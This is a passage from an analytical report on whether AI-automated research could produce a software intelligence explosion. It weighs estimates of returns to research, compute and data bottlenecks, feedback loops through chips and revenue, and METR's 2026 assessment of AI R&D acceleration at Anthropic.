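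Ho and Whitfill used the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

They then tried a second method, which measures effort at a single company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), and its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). Compute made up about two thirds of its research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year (a factor of 3),

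r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Counting papers therefore puts language models well above the threshold, while counting OpenAI's resources puts them slightly below it. Neither method is clearly better. OpenAI's figures include the compute its researchers used but omit everything it learned from people elsewhere.

The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, and experts disagree about that rate. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The following values come from using those estimates, and the 4.5-month doubling from the worked example, in the same calculation.

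| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main training stage, largest models) | 0.80 |
| 3-fold (used by Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 6.3-fold (the 4.5-month doubling) | 1.6 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.0 |

The higher estimates partly cover a later period than the spending figures, so the two don't match exactly. But disagreement about one input is enough to move r from a value that implies a clear slowdown to one that implies a strong acceleration.

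Forethought starts from the estimates by field and adjusts them by judgement. It raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements that training efficiency leaves out, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because the company in its scenario gets no new hardware. The threshold is well inside this final range, and the range's width comes more from the adjustments than from the data.

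### Which way the estimates are biased

Counting authors can make the estimate of r too high or too low. In computer vision, if efficiency doubled every nine months and r was about 1.45, the number of authors must have grown by nearly 90% a year. That is plausible for papers that combine vision with deep learning, which was a new subject in 2012. But those authors also drew on older and larger fields that grew more slowly. If the true workforce had grown by 40% a year, the same efficiency gains would give an r of about 2.7.

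Ho and Whitfill think the company-based estimate may be too low for a similar reason. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. They also mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful, because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models.

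Growth in compute pushes the estimates up. Researchers had more computing power every year between 2012 and 2025, and a method that counts only authors attributes the gains from that extra compute to people. Some discoveries are useful only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Forethought adds that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get this benefit. Ho and Whitfill roughly calculate that treating compute as a separate input that stays fixed would reduce all their estimates to below 1.

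Omitting post-training has the opposite effect and lowers estimates of r. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the main training run, such as teaching it to reason or follow instructions. Most estimates measure only the efficiency of the main run. According to Forethought, single innovations in post-training and in the programs around a model have often improved performance on particular tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. These gains multiply those from better training, so including them would raise the growth of A and hence r. A fair correction would also count everyone who works on post-training, which would offset some of the increase.

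The effect on r is less clear if A represents intelligence. If one brilliant system is worth more than many mediocre ones, the estimate of r is too low. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency over the past decade, which would make the estimate too high. Ho and Whitfill leave the question open because nobody knows how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth.

The equation has also never been tested under the conditions it is now used to predict. Economists developed it for researchers and productivity that grow by a few per cent a year, but after full automation, effort might rise a thousandfold in a few years. The equation implies that unlimited effort would produce unlimited progress at once. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait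 for experiments to finish. This is a reason to distrust predictions of extreme speed, but a weaker reason to doubt the claim that r is above 1, which concerns the direction of change.

### Do other feedback loops run away?

Many sceptics start from a point AI Impacts also makes, that positive feedback is common but rarely leads to runaway growth, rather than from estimates of r.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a manufacturer that invests its profits in research, becomes more efficient, earns higher profits, and eventually colonises other planets. No real company has managed this, because a dollar of research often returns less than a dollar. If a firm spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. Teachers train other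 teachers, and better chips run better software for designing chips, yet neither process has run out of control, because each reached some limit or returned less than was put into it.

The essay also uses an old finding that the labour needed to build each aircraft fell by 20% every time the total number built doubled. Each further 20% saving therefore required building twice as many aircraft as the one before. This gives an r of about 0.32, the same as Bloom and colleagues' figure for the economy, although the finding concerns manufacturing rather than research.

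These examples are good evidence that feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. However, several of them stopped short of one for a reason that might not apply to AI. Chips have had very high returns to research, perhaps 5 or more, but a faster chip does only a small part of the work of designing the next one, and engineers do the rest. If AI research were fully automated, each gain in efficiency would increase the whole research workforce. The essay allows for this, concluding that a workforce of superhuman AI researchers might start a rapid acceleration or might be overwhelmed by the rising difficulty of research, and that it isn't yet possible to say which.

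Chollet made a more ambitious version of the argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since its discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet its progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of people and amount of money devoted to it have grown exponentially. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that decades of exponential growth in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in the strength of programs for games such as chess. He concludes that a claim as extraordinary as runaway growth in intelligence needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

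Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In the Stockfish data, doubling computing power adds about 99 points in Elo, the standard chess rating. A program that gains 99 points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in efficiency. Both descriptions are equally correct, and we can't tell from either whether the program could sustain its own improvement.

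The loop depends on how much research a better system can do, and Thorstad's point has real force here. Suppose effective research effort grows only as the square root of efficiency, because ability much less than doubles when efficiency doubles. Acceleration then requires r above 2 instead of above 1, and most of the central estimates for AI are not that high. The argument is strongest against gains in training efficiency, which help research only by raising ability. It is weaker against gains in running efficiency, since a company that halves the cost of running an AI researcher can run two for the same money.

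### Does rising spending refute the loop?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the evidence already refutes the intelligence explosion. If models were increasingly automating their own improvement, each gain should require less human effort and computing. Instead, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi concludes that progress depends on ever larger inputs controlled by humans and is not self-sustaining.

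The figures show that progress up to 2025 depended on growing investment, which hardly anyone disputes, but they fail as a refutation for several reasons.

MMLU has a maximum score of 100%, so gains on it must shrink as models approach the top, even if the models are improving faster than ever. Spending that rises from $52 billion to $250 billion in five years grows by about 37% a year. If progress is measured by efficiency that triples every year, instead of by MMLU, the same spending gives an r of about 3.5. This is a poor estimate because the spending covers much more than research on efficiency, but it shows that the choice of test produced the result.

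A loop can accelerate even if each improvement takes more effort than the last, so the premise is also mistaken. In Forethought's accelerating example, successive doublings take two papers, then three, then four and a half, but the time per doubling falls because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The equation predicts rising effort whenever β is above zero, on both sides of the threshold. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar mistake by counting progress that needs exponentially growing investment as evidence against a takeoff. In computer vision, the number of authors grew by nearly 90% a year, but efficiency grew by about 150%.

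El Louadi also argues that scaling laws, the smooth relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, show no sign of self-acceleration. But these laws describe what happens when developers add compute and keep the method the same. They don't measure how hard it is to find a better method, so they can't show whether r is above or below 1.

A more modest version of the argument holds. People were still doing most AI research in the period El Louadi covers, so the absence of an acceleration is not surprising. For the same reason, the record contains no example of the self-improvement loop working. The only support for the loop comes from applying an equation for human researchers to AI.

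### How long r could stay above 1

A fixed number of chips can do only a finite amount of useful work, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought doubts that this limit lies just above the first systems able to automate AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth capable of science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the best possible. Training those first AI systems will probably also take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

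These are decent reasons to expect a lot of room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly r would decline as efficiency improves. In the worked example, r has to stay at 1.39 while efficiency rises several hundredfold. Suppose instead that the difference λ − β starts at the same 0.39 and shrinks by 0.05 with each doubling, as the easier discoveries run out. The pace then peaks after about 20 months, at a little over three times its starting level, and falls from there. The company would still complete about nine doublings in the time it would take to complete four or five at today's pace.

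## Compute, data and tasks that resist automation

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity that doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles. But if a laboratory doubles its AI researchers without adding chips, each has half as much compute for experiments. The laboratory also has the same data and the same people doing the work AI can't do. How much this matters depends on how well extra AI researchers can make up for limited compute, data and human labor.

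### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, a standard formula for research effort is

F = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

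and γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. Let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and effort rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.

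| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 limits what labour alone can achieve, but the limit can be very high. A laboratory with σ at 0.9 gains about half as much from the first thousandfold increase in labour as one with σ at 1, and it is still far from its limit. Complementarity therefore rules out unlimited acceleration on fixed chips, but a large temporary acceleration is still possible if σ is only slightly below 1.

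In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse a loop in which AI does all the research labour. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's share of research spending. Compute made up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which would put that threshold at 3. If σ is below 1, research effort stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have produced an explosion without AI.

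More researchers could plausibly make up for limited compute by designing experiments more carefully, discarding bad ideas earlier and learning more from small tests. But compute could also plausibly remain a limit, because ideas eventually have to be tested at a realistic size, and more thought can't replace those tests if small models behave differently from large ones.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

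Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If the relative price of labour rises by 1% and compute per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

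Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then repeated the calculation with the number of *near-frontier experiments* in place of raw compute. This number is the compute available for research divided by the compute in one frontier training run, multiplied by a factor for how well smaller runs predict the results of larger ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

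The answers differ because the price of an arithmetic operation fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute can replace other inputs if its price is falling, but that nothing can replace compute if its price is rising.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they dropped the 2024 data or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89 for the first version, slightly below the threshold.

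A more serious weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change, but it would if the true ratio shifted over time.

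These data are too weak to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why better algorithms don't buy more experiments

Whitfill and Wu explain why the loop doesn't necessarily solve this problem by finding algorithms that reduce the compute experiments need. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten near-frontier experiments, and someone finds an algorithm that halves the compute needed for any given performance. The company could now repeat its old experiments with half the compute. But it will also use the algorithm in its next frontier model, which will perform like one trained on twice the compute. Experiments that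 are informative about the new model have to be correspondingly more powerful, so they need as much compute as the old ones did, and the company can still run only ten.

Getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would help more. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, the same chips can support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed, but AI could research ways to raise it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and think more research could plausibly improve the methods.

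*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations needed to develop an innovation from the amount of hardware needed at once. Some ideas are hard to test because they need so much hardware at once. For example, a better way of dividing a training run among thousands of chips may need only a short test, but the test still needs thousands of chips.

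### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of compute saved by the most important algorithmic innovations depends on the size of the training run. Most estimates of software progress assume that this proportion is the same in small and large runs.

One study examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of the gains, the researchers took a small modern model and undid its improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the study did not test,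 such as better data, raises the total to about 76.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Their results, extrapolated to a typical large compute budget in 2023, imply that switching from the LSTM to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they included reduce it by only a further 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors explain a gain of about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

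The study extrapolates a long way. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and anything discovered since. But the direction of the result matters for recursive self-improvement. Some of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may have been a few discoveries becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips, which can't happen in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

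The choice of baseline can determine whether there is any measured progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their yearly gain against that baseline is zero.

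Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a toy model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, capability is simply A × T, and better algorithms raise it in proportion. Once A passes T, only more compute helps.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
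| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |

The algorithms are ten times better in the third row than in the second, but capability is the same. In the last row, doubling compute quadruples capability because it also makes some of the unused algorithms usable. The early history of AI somewhat resembles the third row. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the field's basic ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the resources to use them.

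Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that an AI with a fixed stock of chips would get stuck in this way. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and so had little reason to look for other kinds. Such an AI would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many of these algorithms there are.

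### How large is the correction?

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that scale-dependence only slightly weakens the case for a software explosion. He thinks AI companies compare each new model with a recent one, not with a design from a decade ago, so compute has little time to grow between the two.

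In his made-up example, a company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it should run the 2026 algorithms with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations and estimate how many the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result. If they would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

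That correction cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, so this doesn't show that r is below 1, but even a modest correction could matter a lot when the estimates are so close to the threshold. Davidson had been more worried in September. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggested that holding training compute constant might halve the speed of algorithmic progress, and that this could very plausibly block a software explosion.

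Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that models can improve without much larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute was perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

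A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that "most" leaves room for the most powerful models to have used more. Even so, these figures are evidence against a tight limit on *training* compute. They are much weaker evidence against a limit on compute for experiments, because Anthropic's total compute was growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went to serving customers, but Anthropic still found its better algorithms while buying far more compute, so its experience doesn't show what AI researchers could find without additional compute.

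### Running out of human data

Models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress.

A limited quantity of data is a bigger problem for scaling than for the software loop. Forethought points out that better software achieves the same capability with less compute and data, and that researchers can use the same text in every experiment. It considers shortages of high-quality data and of data covering the right skills more serious.

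AI companies have improved their training data by filtering out bad text and paying experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. This works until the data are about as good as the best people can make them. After that, AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen, by thinking for much longer about a problem and then training on the result, or by practising on difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Both methods already work in some subjects, but they use compute that the loop also needs for experiments.

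A less obvious shortage is of writing about new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it, not just the original paper. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Current models need far more examples than people do, so an AI might match human researchers on techniques it learned from their work but fall behind them on the ones it invents. It could write the missing explanations itself, but a few papers wouldn't be enough, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

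Forethought concludes that these shortages would slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. For example, if successive steps would otherwise take 8, 6 and 4.5 months, making each 50% longer would change them to 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step would still be shorter than the one before.

The weak point is the assumption that the penalty stays the same. If it compounded, the steps would take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, or 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, and progress would slow down. This could happen if good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond what people understand. It seems unlikely for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers however difficult they are, and more likely for choosing research directions, where it may take months to find out whether a choice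 was right.

A shortage of data could also delay the start of the loop. Forethought finds this plausible because there is plenty of code to learn from but very little data that shows good research taste.

Outside AI research, the argument depends on AI discovering a much more efficient way of learning. Forethought thinks such a method would probably transfer to other work, because learning methods generalise far better than the models they produce. For example, the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, produced networks that mastered chess and Go, though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. A learner that needed no more examples than a person could then pick up most jobs from a few months of data. This is a good answer to the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, but it helps less in fields such as biology, where even a perfect learner has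 to wait for cells to grow. Such slow feedback wouldn't stop AI from improving itself, but it could delay AGI, if that means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left after they account for compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data explain most of this remainder. He adds that true algorithmic advances, including new optimisers, changes to the transformer, and reinforcement learning that finally worked, had begun to contribute more by 2025. But he attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

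In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested a version of the claim by separating improvements in data from improvements in models. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly published successor with a better optimiser and many other changes. Their oldest dataset, from 2019, held about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest, from 2025, was much larger, and its makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered much less.

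This result and the finding that the transformer produced most of the progress can both be true if one large algorithmic advance was followed by several years in which most of the improvement came from data. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the largest algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that later changes to the transformer itself saved fairly little compute. They do put the gain from better data at no more than about threefold, but they call that figure highly uncertain.

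Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that earlier estimates mostly ignored data quality and scale-dependence. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI can keep producing the same kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to be a one-time gain, since the amount of bad text to remove is limited. They are more optimistic about post-training data, because AI could help design the tasks that models are trained on.

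### When AI does nine tenths of the work

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI makes nine of those weeks' work instant. People still need a week for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. No further improvement in the automated part can raise this figure. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If f is 0.9, a tenfold improvement in the automated work makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold improvement makes it 9.2 times as fast.

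Even this can be too optimistic for a large laboratory that runs many projects at once. If one team in ten does the work that AI can't, automating the other nine teams' work shortens each project but doesn't let the remaining team finish more of them. The laboratory completes ten times as many projects only if staff from the other teams can join the remaining team and do its work equally well, and an excellent programmer may not be as good at judging research directions.

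However, the tenfold limit assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. If researchers can do more of the automated work to save some of the human work, the limit is higher. For instance, an AI that runs a thousand cheap simulations may make it easier for a person to decide which expensive experiment to try. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, that AI takes over one by one. In a formula of this kind, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output on 90% of the tasks allows a hundredfold increase in research if people can move freely to the remaining tasks.

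The most important reply is that the automated share of the work rises past 90%. The simple limit on the speedup is tenfold at 90%, twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. If each generation of AI halves the work left for people, the limit doubles each time, and it disappears at full automation.

But the last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the limit on the speedup, just as going from 80% to 90% does, but it could easily take longer if the remaining work depends on taste or on trust between people. Chan and colleagues conclude that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but they note that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

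### How many researchers can work at once?

Trammell's concern about dividing research among millions of virtual researchers would remain even if AI could do every task. Suppose a fifth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. A million copies of an AI could finish the rest almost at once, but they couldn't make the whole project more than five times as fast.

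The growth equation allows for some loss of this kind by raising research effort to the power λ. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 126 times as fast, and adding more always helps. But in a chain of dependent steps, extra copies eventually stop helping. An AI that thinks faster can still finish the chain sooner, so speed and the number of copies aren't interchangeable.

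A laboratory can also pursue many projects at once, which makes the limit less severe for the field than for a single project. Its severity depends on how often an important discovery has to wait for another. Most of the hundreds of small adjustments in a training contest can proceed in parallel, but the methods for training a new architecture well probably have to wait for the architecture. Trammell's other concern, recombining the results, applies even to independent projects, because improvements that work separately may overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer's improvements.

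### Adding chips and revenue to the loop

All these limits could change if compute grows through the slower feedback loops in which AI helps design chips and earns the money to buy them.

In an April 2026 working paper that Cunningham and colleagues build on, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when a system with several such loops accelerates. They list everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency and compute, and measure how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other. These elasticities form a square table, or matrix. Progress accelerates without outside help if the matrix's *dominant eigenvalue* is above 1. The dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a joint increase in all the inputs, once their proportions have settled.

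In this made-up example with two inputs, each entry is the effect of a 1% increase in the input at the top of its column.

| | 1% more software efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress per year | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Compute added per year | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Software can't sustain an acceleration by itself, because a 1% rise in efficiency raises yearly software progress by only 0.8%, so the growth rate falls. Compute can't either, because a 1% rise in compute raises the amount added each year by only 0.7%. But each also speeds up the other. A 1% rise in compute raises yearly software progress by 0.3%, and a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the compute added each year by 0.4%. If both rise by 1%, yearly software progress and the compute added each year therefore each rise by 1.1%, and both growth rates go up. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these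 four effects.

With two inputs, there is a simple test. If neither loop is strong enough alone, the two together are strong enough when the product of their shortfalls is smaller than the product of the cross-effects:

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06, which is less than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The cross-effects determine the outcome. If both were 0.2, their product would be 0.04, the eigenvalue would be about 0.96, and growth would slow down.

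Passing the test doesn't imply a dramatic acceleration. If software and compute start out growing at the same rate in the example, both are growing only 26% faster by the time each has increased tenfold. The test also doesn't show how long a tenfold increase takes.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same test within software, to the efficiency of training models and of running them. They show that the two could sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. But they think the link between the two is currently weak, because METR found that agents in the NanoGPT speedrun gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars.

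The loop through revenue is harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues list five further elasticities to estimate, including how much economic output rises as AI improves. Companies are buying more compute as their models get better, but investors pay for much of it because they expect future revenue. That is still a feedback loop, but it depends on investors' confidence and could stop suddenly.

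Growth in compute also has limits. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026. If that continued to quadruple annually, it would pass $10 trillion a year after four years, about a third of the current output of the United States. The economy would have to grow much faster for the trend to last that long. Data centres also face political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition got at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

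## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most of the data that would show how much AI speeds up AI research is held privately by a few companies. Anthropic opened some of its records to METR in the autumn of 2026, and several companies have published figures on how much their staff use AI. These figures range from benchmark scores to lines of code, and only some are relevant to whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

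### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

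The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
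| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. The range of estimates across different choices of analysis is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which is valid only if one particular method is right. The lowest estimate in that range shows hardly any acceleration.

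METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would distort the comparison, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are the better guide. A single company's curve can also steepen because the company is catching up with its rivals or has made a one-off jump in compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered catching up and a compute jump as explanations for a burst of progress in spring 2026.

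Scores for newer, unreleased models make a one-off jump less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The newer scores also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier model's system card, the document that reports a model's test results.

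Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of this evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

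*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies. The companies do give it access and free tokens, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

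These arrangements are a reason for some caution, but the limits of the measure matter more. AECI covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to broader work. Several benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores. This would normally hide progress, but it also makes the index depend on the few tests that are still hard.

### Compute, AI or something else

Anthropic was buying far more compute throughout this period, but that could explain the acceleration only if compute had grown faster than before, because steady growth had already helped to produce the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in each domain and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer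 than 10<sup>26</sup> operations supports the same conclusion.

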